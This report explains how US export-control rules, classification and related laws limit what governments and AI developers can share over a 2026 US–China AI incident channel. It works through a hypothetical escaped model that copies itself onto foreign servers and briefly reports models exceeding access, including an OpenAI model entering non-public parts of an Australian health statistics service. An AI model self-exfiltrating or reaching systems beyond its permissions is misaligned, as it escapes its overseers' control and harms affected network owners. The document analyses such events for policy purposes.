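# How export controls, classification and secrecy laws limit the sharing of AI incident details between governments

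## What an AI incident warning contains and who would send it

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does. The term includes deliberate misuse, the theft of a model, and cases where a model acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. Because models run on networked computers, an incident that starts in one country may cause harm in another, whose government will want to know about it.

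In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct line, the incident channel, on which each could warn the other of serious AI incidents. The summit announcement did not change any statute or regulation, so existing laws still limit what a caller may say. US export controls restrict what companies may tell foreigners about certain technology. US classification rules restrict what officials may tell them about information the government has marked as damaging to national security if disclosed. China has its own laws on state secrets, data, software flaws and technology exports. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules to address other dangers, such as spies, weapons programmes and foreign rivals, but the rules may still apply to the people who best understand an AI incident.

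### The incident channel

The US and China had been discussing AI risks since at least May 2026, when their leaders met in Beijing. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that the delegations planned a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models. After talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, noted that Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI". The proposal left out export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

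It accepted within the week. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American text refers to a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses the same phrase but with "AI" instead of "SI". Both also announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, covers the channel in a single sentence. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports as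 a separate item.

The difference in names may not matter, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI generally. But many people use the term only for systems far beyond human ability, and neither announcement defines it. An official could use that narrower meaning as an excuse not to report an incident with a moderately capable model.

A week after the summit, Bessent was still planning to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). So the September texts probably settled that there would be a line but not how it would work. Bessent, speaking on an Axios interview programme, said the talks had also covered AI agents that nobody controls and non-state actors who use AI for cyber or biological threats. He said one event that had impressed the Chinese was when Kimi, a Chinese model,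 sent sensitive Chinese data to the US developer Anthropic.

Bessent's fullest description of the channel came in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text the Treasury released, either nation could use the channel to promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models". If "its" refers to the country giving the alert, each government reports on models from its own side. Washington would then be responsible for reporting an American model running out of control in China. The Kimi case would fit this arrangement badly, because the model was Chinese but an American company received the data.

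Bessent expected the wider dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release and ways to keep human judgment in control. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary lists neither subject. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

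When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump spoke against global regulation of AI and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. In an interview the next day, Bessent said one major achievement was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report of that interview, does not mention the incident channel or say whether the November round of the dialogue took place. It says the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced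 chips three days before the summit. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The announcements do not list what an alert must or may contain. Bessent's November remarks gave no start date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). As of 17 November, EconoTimes found nothing in public on who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert. It was also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give, as Berkowitz (2026) had observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* when the agreement came out.

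Christopher LaRoche, whose *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article on the channel is cited by EconoTimes, argues that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one government could mistake a technical event for an attack. That risk is a reason to share more over the channel, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that does not reveal sensitive details.

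### The same words from a developer and from an official

Export controls are government rules on what may leave a country, who may receive it and for what use. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main rules for items with both civilian and military uses, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules cover certain kinds of information as well as physical goods, so an email or a conversation can be an export. Most exports need no permission. Those that do require a license from BIS, which covers a particular item going to a particular recipient. Export controls can also apply directly to AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks.

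A classification marking is a label (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) that an authorised official puts on government information whose disclosure would damage national security. The marking limits who may see the information, and a foreign government may see it only if someone with the authority to release it approves. Classification generally applies only to information the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's own discovery does not become classified merely because it is alarming.

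Suppose a warning includes the sentence "the model is running on servers in Guangzhou". If an engineer at the developer learned this from the company's own logs, she has no classified information to protect. Her lawyer would check whether the sentence conveys controlled technology, which a bare statement of location is very unlikely to do. If an intelligence officer learned the same thing from an intercepted message, the export rules matter little to him. He may not repeat the sentence to a Chinese diplomat without authority, even if the engineer has already said it in public, because his saying it would confirm what the United States can intercept.

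When they discuss how the model works, the engineer is the one who has to worry about making an export. The official may have nothing classified to protect and may also benefit from the EAR's exceptions for the government's own business.

The obvious route for a warning is therefore for the developer to tell Washington, which is not ordinarily an export, and for Washington to tell Beijing. The September announcements suggest only this route, since they describe a line between governments and give companies no place on it. But it is unlikely to suffice. The Chinese side will have questions that no official can answer, and once an engineer joins the call to answer them, the developer is speaking to a foreign government. A developer may also want to contact the people whose machines are affected, such as a cloud company in Shanghai, without waiting for diplomats. A Chinese official or engineer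 who wants to confirm the report would also have to consider China's own secrecy rules.

### The sample report

A hypothetical warning helps show where these laws restrict sharing. In this one, a US developer discovers that one of its models has copied itself out of the company's systems and spread through computers in several countries, including China. The developer and the US government hold eight pieces of information between them, and someone proposes sending all eight to the Chinese government.

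| Item | Content | What the recipient could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The fact of the incident, with times and places | Alert its own responders and treat the event as an accident |
| B | Network addresses, and file fingerprints (short codes that identify a file) to search for | Find the affected machines and cut them off |
| C | What the model did on the machines it reached | Guess what it will do next |
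| D | A software flaw the model used, which the software's maker has not yet fixed | Close the way in, or use the flaw to break in elsewhere |
| E | Hazardous technical text the model produced, described only by type | Judge how bad the danger is and which experts to call |
| F | Details of the model's training and of the safeguard that failed | Check its own models for the same weakness, or learn how to build a better one |
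| G | The model weights (the numbers a trained model consists of), or access to the model, for joint analysis | Test countermeasures on the real thing, or keep the model and run it |
| H | An intelligence intercept showing the spread inside China | Find machines that B would miss, or find out how the United States listens |

The developer holds items A to G. Only the government holds H.

Item A and some of item C have already crossed a border, in a private developer's disclosure about a foreign government's system. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that were not open to the public. EconoTimes reports that the company found no evidence of access to records tied to individual patients or clients. This was a fairly easy case, since Australia is an ally and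 the statement needed none of the harder items.

A warning limited to items A, B and C, which is roughly what Chan's proposal for limited technical exchanges points to, may be enough for the first hours, but it does not fully solve LaRoche's problem of misreading. If Chinese defenders find an American model moving through their networks, Washington will tell them it is an accident, but it would say the same about a deliberate attack. Item A gives the defenders no way to check the claim. Items B and C give them some evidence, and D and F would let them work out for themselves whether the model's behaviour is consistent with an accident. The details that make a warning believable are therefore often the ones there is most reason to protect by law.

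Item H, the intercept, may be the best evidence anyone has of what is happening inside China. Beijing therefore needs it more than any other item, but Washington also has the most reason to withhold it. Officials might try to pass on the substance without revealing the source, for instance by adding a few addresses to item B, but a careful reader in Beijing could still ask how the Americans got the information.

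Item E deliberately gives only the kind of text, such as instructions for making a toxic chemical, and leaves out the instructions. The recipient would probably ask for more, and each further detail would bring the description closer to the hazardous text.

### A ban, a need for permission, and doubt

Different legal obstacles may stop an item from reaching Beijing, and they need different remedies. This report distinguishes them for analysis; neither government has sorted the obstacles to an incident warning this way.

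Sometimes the law forbids disclosure, and the person holding the information has no power to change that. For example, an intelligence analyst who has item H but no authority to release it cannot lawfully share it, however good her intentions, unless the law allows disclosure in urgent cases.

In other cases the law allows the disclosure if the right official agrees beforehand, and the obstacle is mostly time. If a developer needs a license to share item G and the answer takes weeks, the requirement is effectively a ban when the model spreads in hours. A flat prohibition that a senior official can waive with one phone call may cause less delay than a license application. What would reach Beijing on the first night therefore depends on how fast permission comes as well as whether it can be given.

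Doubt about the law can stop a warning even when no statute forbids it, and this is harder to see from outside. The disclosure may be lawful, but the sender cannot be sure and so says nothing. For item F, whether a description of a failed safeguard counts as controlled technology depends on how much it reveals and on definitions written for other purposes. A company's lawyer will see that the company could face penalties for saying too much, while nothing in the September announcements penalises it for keeping quiet. The harm from silence falls mainly on strangers abroad, so the safe course for the lawyer is to advise the company to wait.

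If the law bans sharing the details, only someone with the power to change or waive the rule can fix that. If permission is slow, the remedy is faster decisions or approvals given in advance. If the lawyer is unsure what the law allows, a page of published guidance from the agency in charge might be enough, and it would be easier to provide than the other remedies. She has no such guidance for now. She also may not know whom to call, because neither government has said who will staff the channel or what counts as a serious incident.

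## When telling a foreigner something counts as an export

A lawyer clearing the sample report would probably start with the EAR, because they cover most civilian technology. She would ask whether the information is "technology", whether it is needed to make or use something on the government's control list, whether the developer would be "releasing" it or sending it abroad, and whether the EAR require a license for that destination. If the answer to any of these questions is no, the content of the message does not require a license, although the identity of the recipient still might.

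BIS does not appear to have publicly applied this test to an AI incident. The answers here for the sample report are inferred from the regulations and BIS's guidance on other subjects, and BIS might answer differently.

### Is the information technology?

The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, the information can take any form, including a formula or a spoken remark, and an item can be a physical product, software or other technology. "Development" includes everything before mass production, from design research to testing prototypes, so rough research notes may qualify as well as a finished manual. Most of the present wording comes from a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) issued as part of a general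 reform of export controls, long before governments needed to tell each other about incidents such as the escape of a language model.

The word "necessary" limits what counts as technology. Investigators can announce where an aircraft crashed, for example, without helping anyone to build one. Under a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, information that is not technology is outside the EAR altogether, apart from some rules on foreign boycotts. It is therefore less restricted than information that is merely exempt from licensing, and most of BIS's restrictions on particular recipients do not apply to it.

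Item A, the bare fact of the incident, should fall outside the definition, because knowing that a model has spread, and when and where, does not help anyone train or run one. Item B should too, because a file fingerprint lets a defender recognise a file already on her machine but not rebuild it, and a network address only tells her where to look. The answer changes if the Chinese side asks for the file itself, which the developer might well want to send, because the file is software and software is an item in its own right.

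Most of item C, the account of what the model did, is probably safe to share as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) explain that the agency's controls on hacking tools do not affect people who describe the tactics of malicious actors, name products that may contain a flaw, or alert network owners to a possible attack. BIS presumably had human attackers in mind, but its reasoning does not depend on the attacker being human.

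Item C is difficult because a good account of what happened tends to explain how to do it. "The model compressed its weights and copied them to 40 servers" would not help an engineer much. But if the developer adds the compression method and settings that let the model still run on ordinary hardware, an engineer could use those details to run a large model cheaply, so they probably count as technology. The regulations do not specify how detailed a description must be to count as technology, so the lawyer has to judge whether a competent reader could use the message to build or operate something.

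### Is it needed for something on the control list?

Even if item C contains some technology, it may not need a license. EAR controls apply to technology that is "required" to develop, produce or use items on the Commerce Control List, according to the rule reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*. The list has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, each with five groups, lettered A to E. Each entry has a control number that begins with its category and group. In 4E001, for example, the 4 stands for computers, the E for technology, and the last three digits identify the entry. A number beginning with 4D refers to computer software.

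Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list falls into a category called EAR99. Exporters can normally send EAR99 items to China without a license, unless the recipient or the intended use poses a problem. The category includes a great deal of ordinary commercial technology, but also some unusual technology that can cause harm.

"Required" has a narrower meaning in the EAR than in everyday speech. It covers only the part of the technology that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. The definition gives the example of a product that is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. If techniques A, B and C allow a manufacturer to reach only 399 MHz, they are not "required" technology, even though nobody could make the product without them. If adding D and E takes the product to 400 MHz, only D and E are required. An engineer could therefore explain a good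 deal about a controlled product without disclosing controlled technology, but only if she knew exactly which parts to leave out, which she may not know during an emergency.

### Exports that never leave the country

A conversation inside the United States can count as an export, just as a call or email abroad can. A deemed export occurs when someone releases or otherwise transfers technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The rule covers source code, which programmers read and write, but not object code, which computers run.

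A release can happen through an oral or written exchange, or when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals the technology. Seeing the item is not enough by itself. A Chinese diplomat could look at a map of infected machines on the developer's screen without learning how anything works, but if the screen also showed the source code of the program that runs the model, the developer would have released that code. The rules apply even if they meet in Washington, because "foreign person" includes foreign governments and their diplomatic missions.

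An individual is a foreign person if they are not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* page confirms that the rule excludes naturalised citizens and permanent residents. A release to anyone else counts as an export to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco grew up in China, later became a Canadian citizen and now has a US work visa. Telling her something counts as an export to Canada. If she were still only a Chinese citizen, it would count as an export to China. If she then received a green card, it would not be an export.

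This can interfere with an incident response before anyone tries to warn the Chinese government. The developer's own team may include a Chinese citizen on a work visa who understands the failed safeguard best. If the team finds information that requires a license to export to China, her colleagues cannot legally explain it to her without one, even though none of them intends to pass it to the Chinese government. A company that regularly handles controlled technology may already have a license for her usual work, but an incident is likely to produce information that the company did not foresee when it applied, such as details of a new hacking tool.

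A developer with offices abroad has a similar problem there. If its London office tells an Indian engineer about controlled US technology, this is a deemed reexport to India. The EAR make exceptions for permanent and regular employees, but the conditions can include screening them for contacts with certain countries, including China. A contractor who joins for the weekend to help with an emergency would probably not qualify.

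Commerce's order to Anthropic of 12 June 2026 shows how disruptive a deemed-export rule can be. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required a license before the company could give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and it expressly included deemed exports. The models had not been under export restrictions before, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the order unprecedented. The order also affected Anthropic's customers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether foreign employees or contractors could reach the models through business software or automated workflows.

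Late in June, Commerce dropped Mythos 5's license requirement for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June, it lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). If a model under such restrictions began to spread, the developer might have to take foreign engineers off the investigation until it had a license for them.

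A court might not agree with Commerce's reading. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises the question of whether letting a foreigner use a model "releases" any technology, leaving aside employees who work directly with the weights. A ruling that it doesn't would help ordinary users more than an incident team, whose members may well need to work with the weights to find out what went wrong.

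### Item D and the controls on hacking tools

Whether a listed item needs a license for China depends on why the government controls it. Each entry on the list gives one or more reasons, such as national security or anti-terrorism, and a table called the Country Chart shows which reasons apply to which countries. Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* shows that software for directing certain hacking tools falls under the first national security column, which applies to China and almost every other country. An exporter therefore needs a license or an exception to send the software to China.

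These controls matter for item D, the unfixed software flaw. They centre on "intrusion software", which the EAR define as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's defences. The software must also either extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, added these controls to its list in 2013, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security rule that brought them into US law in 2021.

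BIS's first proposal, published in the Federal Register (2015), was much broader. It would have treated proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them as controlled technology, so item D might have needed a license from the start. Under the current rules, whether item D needs a license depends on how much the developer sends along with the flaw.

| What the developer sends | Where it falls | License needed for the Chinese government? |
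|---|---|---|
| The name of the flawed product, with a warning to its users | Outside these controls | No |
| A description of the flaw and how the model found it | Not on the control list | Not normally |
| A working exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in) | EAR99 | Not normally |
| An explanation of how to develop intrusion software | 4E001.c | Yes, unless the exclusion for cyber incident response applies |
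| A tool designed to generate, deliver or direct intrusion software | 4D004 | Yes |

The developer can send a working exploit more freely than an explanation of how to write one (third and fourth rows), which may seem backwards. BIS confirms in its FAQs that exploits are not on the list, and that a researcher needs no permission to disclose one privately to a foreign software maker. Some malicious programs both break into computers and direct other programs that do the same. BIS treats these as intrusion software rather than as controlled tools, so much of what the escaped model left behind on Chinese machines might be EAR99 too.

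Item D contains only the flaw, so the developer can probably send it without a license. Follow-up questions are more likely to cause trouble. If the Chinese responders ask how the model got past their antivirus software, an answer detailed enough to help them detect the method may also let someone reproduce it, which would move the conversation from the second row to the fourth. The exclusion for incident response may well apply, but the engineer would have to know about it during the call.

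Sending item D may still be unwise, because the same flaw may exist on thousands of American computers. The EAR does not address the flaw, so the developer is left to weigh that risk. The software's maker is usually the safest first recipient, because it can fix the flaw for everyone.

### Item F and the training of AI models

Item F describes how the developer trained the model and why a safeguard failed. Much of this is probably technology, since someone could use it to develop a similar model. A very general account may be exempt, because the EAR exclude "non-proprietary system descriptions". They also exclude information that the developer has already published. The rest is likely to be the developer's own unpublished methods, which are also the part Chinese engineers would learn most from.

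No entry on the control list appears to cover general-purpose AI models in a way that makes methods of training them "required" technology. The EAR's definitions cross-reference "model weights" to entry 4E091, but this concerns the weights themselves, which are item G. The June order also suggests that the list has no such entry. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that Commerce relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule that lets BIS inform a particular person that certain exports need a license. Commerce would hardly have needed an order to a single company if the list had already covered such models. Item F is therefore probably EAR99 in most cases, and the developer could normally send it to China without a license.

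However, item F could become controlled by accident. Advanced AI computers are on the list, and entry 4E001 covers technology for the development, production or use of listed computers. An engineer who explains how the developer trained its model may also explain how it designed or assembled the machines. The definition of "use" joins six activities with "and", from operation to refurbishing, so advice on operation alone may not count as "use". Saying how many chips the developer used should not be a problem.

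The developer might instead have specially modified the model to produce hacking tools, perhaps to test its customers' defences. The model might then fall under 4D004, as software for generating intrusion software, and details of how the developer trained it might be controlled technology. A general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking is harder to fit into this entry, since "specially designed" depends on what the developer was trying to make. BIS has not said publicly whether the entry covers either kind of model.

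BIS could also impose a license requirement immediately by writing to the developer. In the EAR the word "item" includes technology, so such a letter could cover training details as well as access to the model. A future entry might also control models above a certain level of capability. The definition of "required" would then treat the two halves of item F differently. Training methods that lift a model above the threshold would be controlled, but a description of the safeguard might not be, because a safeguard restrains what the model does and is not responsible for its capability. This could give developers a reason to keep the two kinds of information in separate documents before an incident.

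### Military information

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are stricter. They cover items on the US Munitions List and related "technical data", which is broadly the information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify those items. The ITAR have no equivalent of EAR99, so information they cover needs authorisation for any foreign recipient unless an exemption applies. The State Department has a policy of denying licenses for China, so an application has little chance of success, whereas one under the EAR might be approved.

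The ITAR also count more of a person's nationalities than the EAR do. In the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, releasing technical data to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or is now a permanent resident. The engineer who exchanged Chinese for Canadian citizenship counts as Canadian under the EAR, but under the ITAR releasing technical data to her would also be an export to China, which the policy of denial rules out in practice.

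An incident with an ordinary commercial model should not involve the ITAR. The ITAR might apply if the developer had adapted the model for a weapons system, since parts of items C and F could then be technical data. They might also cover item D, because BIS notes in its FAQs that military exploits for offensive use may be on the Munitions List, in which case the ITAR take precedence over the EAR. A developer that supplies both businesses and the armed forces might need some time to work out which rules apply to a flaw its model found.

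### What a mistake can cost

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, the maximum civil penalty for each violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation to roughly $375,000 today, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. PolicyRisk's figure of about $377,700 for 2026 is the limit under a related statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. For a willful violation, a court can impose a fine of up to $1 million and send an individual to prison for up to 20 years. The civil maximum under the ITAR is more than $1.2 million.

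Civil liability under the EAR is strict, so the government does not have to prove intent or carelessness. If an engineer explains controlled technology to a colleague, mistakenly believing he has a green card, the company has violated the rules. It would still be liable if she were trying to prevent a disaster. That motive would make a criminal case very unlikely, since prosecutors must show that the person acted willfully. BIS can also reduce a civil penalty or decide not to seek one, especially if the company reports itself. But a lawyer cannot promise a client this leniency in advance.

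A large AI developer could easily afford a $375,000 penalty, even several times over if BIS counted each disclosure separately. It would probably worry more about losing its right to export, which BIS can take away, and about its standing with a department that can stop it from selling a new model. Commerce's letter to Anthropic threatened both civil and criminal penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Individual engineers have more to fear from the criminal provisions, even if the risk is remote, and the company would be asking them to share the incident details.

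For items A and B, and for the clearer parts of C, the lawyer can be fairly confident in her reading of the rules. For D and F, she would probably want BIS to confirm it. She can ask BIS to classify the information, but under the EAR a company may not rely on a classification as a ruling that the regulations apply. The answer may also come too late to help.

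## When the recipient triggers the license requirement

Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that even EAR99 technology is subject to BIS's rules on who may receive it and for what purpose. The developer's lawyer therefore needs to know who will read the message.

### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a license even when the item is otherwise uncontrolled. Under section 744.11 of the EAR, BIS may list an organisation if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the organisation threatens US national security or foreign policy interests. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The engineers' association IEEE (2019) warned its members that the list includes research institutions and government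 bodies as well as companies.

Each Entity List entry states which items need a license and how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will treat applications. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) gives the terms for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. With narrow exceptions, every item subject to the EAR needs a license, BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, and no license exceptions are available. The law firm Wiley's *US Commerce Department Authorizes the Release of Technology to Huawei* notes that the license requirement covers even basic EAR99 technology.

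Suppose item C explains the escaped model's compression method. The explanation is probably EAR99 technology, so an engineer could normally email it to a Chinese university. If the university were on the Entity List with terms like Huawei's, she would need a license to send the same email. The exclusion for cyber incident response would not help her, because it removes technology from an entry on the control list but leaves it subject to the EAR. She could still send the university items A and B.

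She could also avoid the problem by publishing the explanation, because the EAR do not cover published information. But information counts as published only if the public can get it and pass it on freely, and incident responders often restrict who may receive and pass on what they share. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels tell recipients how widely they may share a message. Publication would also give the compression method to anyone who wanted to run a stolen model cheaply.

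### Who in China would receive the warning

On the Chinese side of the incident channel, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs or the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, might take the first call. An obvious recipient for technical details is CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team, which accepts reports from abroad around the clock. According to its English page, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China*, it had partnerships with 274 teams in 81 countries and regions by 2021. None of these three bodies appears to be on the Entity List.

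These officials would probably want advice from people who build AI models, and two of the most likely advisers are on the Entity List. BIS added Zhipu, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, in March 2025. It linked both to China's military modernisation. The academy also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China presents as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Both still seem to have been on the list in mid-2026. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports one removal in November 2025, without naming the entity, and no changes in the first half of 2026.

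If the Chinese ministry brings a Zhipu engineer onto the call, anything the developer explains to him goes to Zhipu. The developer has the same problem if it writes only to the ministry but knows that the ministry will forward the message. Under the EAR, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that deliberately avoiding the facts is no defence, so the lawyer cannot solve the problem by not asking who else will receive the information.

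The owner of the infected machines may be listed too. The 38 Huawei affiliates that BIS added in August 2020 include Huawei Cloud Guangzhou and Huawei Cloud Shanghai. If the model is running on their servers, sending even EAR99 technology to the company best placed to switch it off requires a license.

Some companies may face the same restrictions without appearing on the list. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which covers any foreign company at least half owned by listed organisations. Soon afterwards, during trade talks with China, BIS suspended the rule until 10 November 2026. The law firm Miller & Chevalier expected it to take effect automatically then, unless the talks led to another delay. If the rule is in force, a developer has to find out who owns a Chinese cloud company before explaining anything technical to it.

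In November 2023, BIS removed a Chinese government body, the Ministry of Public Security's Institute of Forensic Science, from the list to get its help against fentanyl. The removal was part of a summit deal between Presidents Biden and Xi to resume cooperation against the drug, and an incident team would need an answer much sooner than such a deal could provide one. A license is unlikely to come quickly either, since Miller & Chevalier report that BIS processed applications more slowly in 2025 and early 2026.

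### Military and intelligence recipients

Section 744.21 restricts exports to "military end users". The term covers the armed forces, national police, government intelligence agencies and anyone whose work is meant to support military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) created a list of military end users that December, but the rule also applies to those not on it.

For China, however, section 744.21 covers only specified items from the control list, and EAR99 technology is not among them. The developer could therefore explain the compression method to an ordinary Chinese police department without a license, as long as the department was not on the Entity List, but would need a license to explain it to Zhipu. BIS proposed in July 2024 to extend the rule to everything subject to the EAR. Miller & Chevalier's review mentions no final version.

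Section 744.22 is stricter and already covers EAR99 items. It requires a license for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that the item is intended, even in part, for a "military-intelligence end user" of China. The term covers the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces, and the rule gives the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department as an example. BIS presumes that it will refuse a license. Commerce relied on this section when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. China's main civilian spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, is not part of the armed forces, so it probably falls under section 744.21 instead.

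Sharing information that is outside the EAR may still require a license under section 744.6, which restricts the activities of "US persons" regardless of the items involved. They need a license to support Chinese military intelligence or, in specified circumstances, the development, production or use of missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. CSET describes the definition of support as extremely broad. It includes performing a service that the person knows may assist a prohibited user, even if all the technology involved is foreign or already public.

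"US person" here includes anyone in the United States. A Chinese engineer on a work visa in San Francisco therefore counts as a US person when she helps someone in Beijing, even though she counts as a foreign person when her colleagues explain controlled technology to her.

It is unclear whether an unpaid warning counts as a service, and BIS does not appear to have addressed the question. Giving a military intelligence unit a list of infected machines would assist it, though perhaps only by helping it protect its own network. But the rule seems to be aimed at people who work for such organisations or help to equip them, and a developer could argue that it does neither when it reports a danger its own model created.

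A civilian emergency team with military ties would be harder to assess. Suppose CNCERT/CC, or a team inside a ministry, borrowed analysts from military intelligence. Borrowing them would not make the team a military intelligence organisation, but section 744.22 could still apply if the developer knew the analysts would take the report back to their own unit, because the information would be partly intended for that unit. Almost any Chinese agency might share a serious warning with the military, and the regulations do not specify how much suspicion amounts to a high probability. The lawyer would need evidence about this team, which she is unlikely to find in one night.

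These rules may become broader. According to CSET, Congress authorised BIS in December 2022 to control US persons' support for any foreign "military, security, or intelligence service". BIS's July 2024 proposals would have used that power. If BIS adopted something similar, the developer would have to ask whether warning the Chinese police or the Ministry of State Security also counted as support.

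### How the FIRST forum suspended Huawei

Because of these rules, computer security teams have already lost a channel for warnings. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) connects teams from companies, governments and universities to warn each other about attacks. FIRST's *Annual Report 2019-2020* (2020) reports more than 530 member teams in 96 countries. But FIRST is a non-profit incorporated in North Carolina, so it has to follow US export law.

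Huawei says its product security team joined in 2010. BIS put the company on the Entity List in May 2019 but issued a temporary license a few days later. Winston & Strawn's *BIS Issues 90-Day Temporary General License Authorizing Certain Exports to Huawei* shows that the license covered cybersecurity research and the disclosure of vulnerabilities. In August, BIS extended the license, removed its permission for work on technical standards and added 46 more Huawei affiliates to the list.

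FIRST suspended Huawei soon afterwards. The European network TF-CSIRT, which keeps a directory of security teams, lists Huawei's membership as ending on 2 September. The Wall Street Journal first reported the suspension later that month. China Economic Review's *Huawei suspended from global forum aimed at combating cybersecurity breaches*, which summarises the Journal's report, says that FIRST told its members in a memo and had taken legal advice. Fierce Telecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei* describes the suspension as temporary and links the advice to the August changes.

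Huawei lost access to some of the forum's discussions and to an automated platform for sharing malware. Android Authority's *HUAWEI suspended from global cyber-security forum, so what does this mean?* (2019) reported that this might slow the company's security patches. Any delay could have left customers who had nothing to do with the dispute exposed to attack for longer.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations (2019), the problem was that nobody was sure whether the information FIRST's members shared might be a restricted technology export. FIRST did not accuse Huawei of misusing anything it had received. FIRST's director, Chris Gibson, told Fierce Telecom that everyone should work to limit the effect of sanctions and export rules on incident responders, and the forum planned to raise the matter with BIS. FIRST also warned that such regulation put the internet's stability and security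 at risk, TechNode (2019) reported.

FIRST's caution was understandable. Malware samples are software, and software that is subject to the EAR needs a license for Huawei even if it is only EAR99. The temporary license would not have covered every sample. Its terms, which BIS later copied into a permanent rule, cover only information about vulnerabilities in items that Huawei owns, possesses or controls, so a malicious program aimed at another company's products would often fall outside them. FIRST could perhaps have kept Huawei in the safer discussions and removed it only from the malware platform, but someone would then have had to check each message before it went out.

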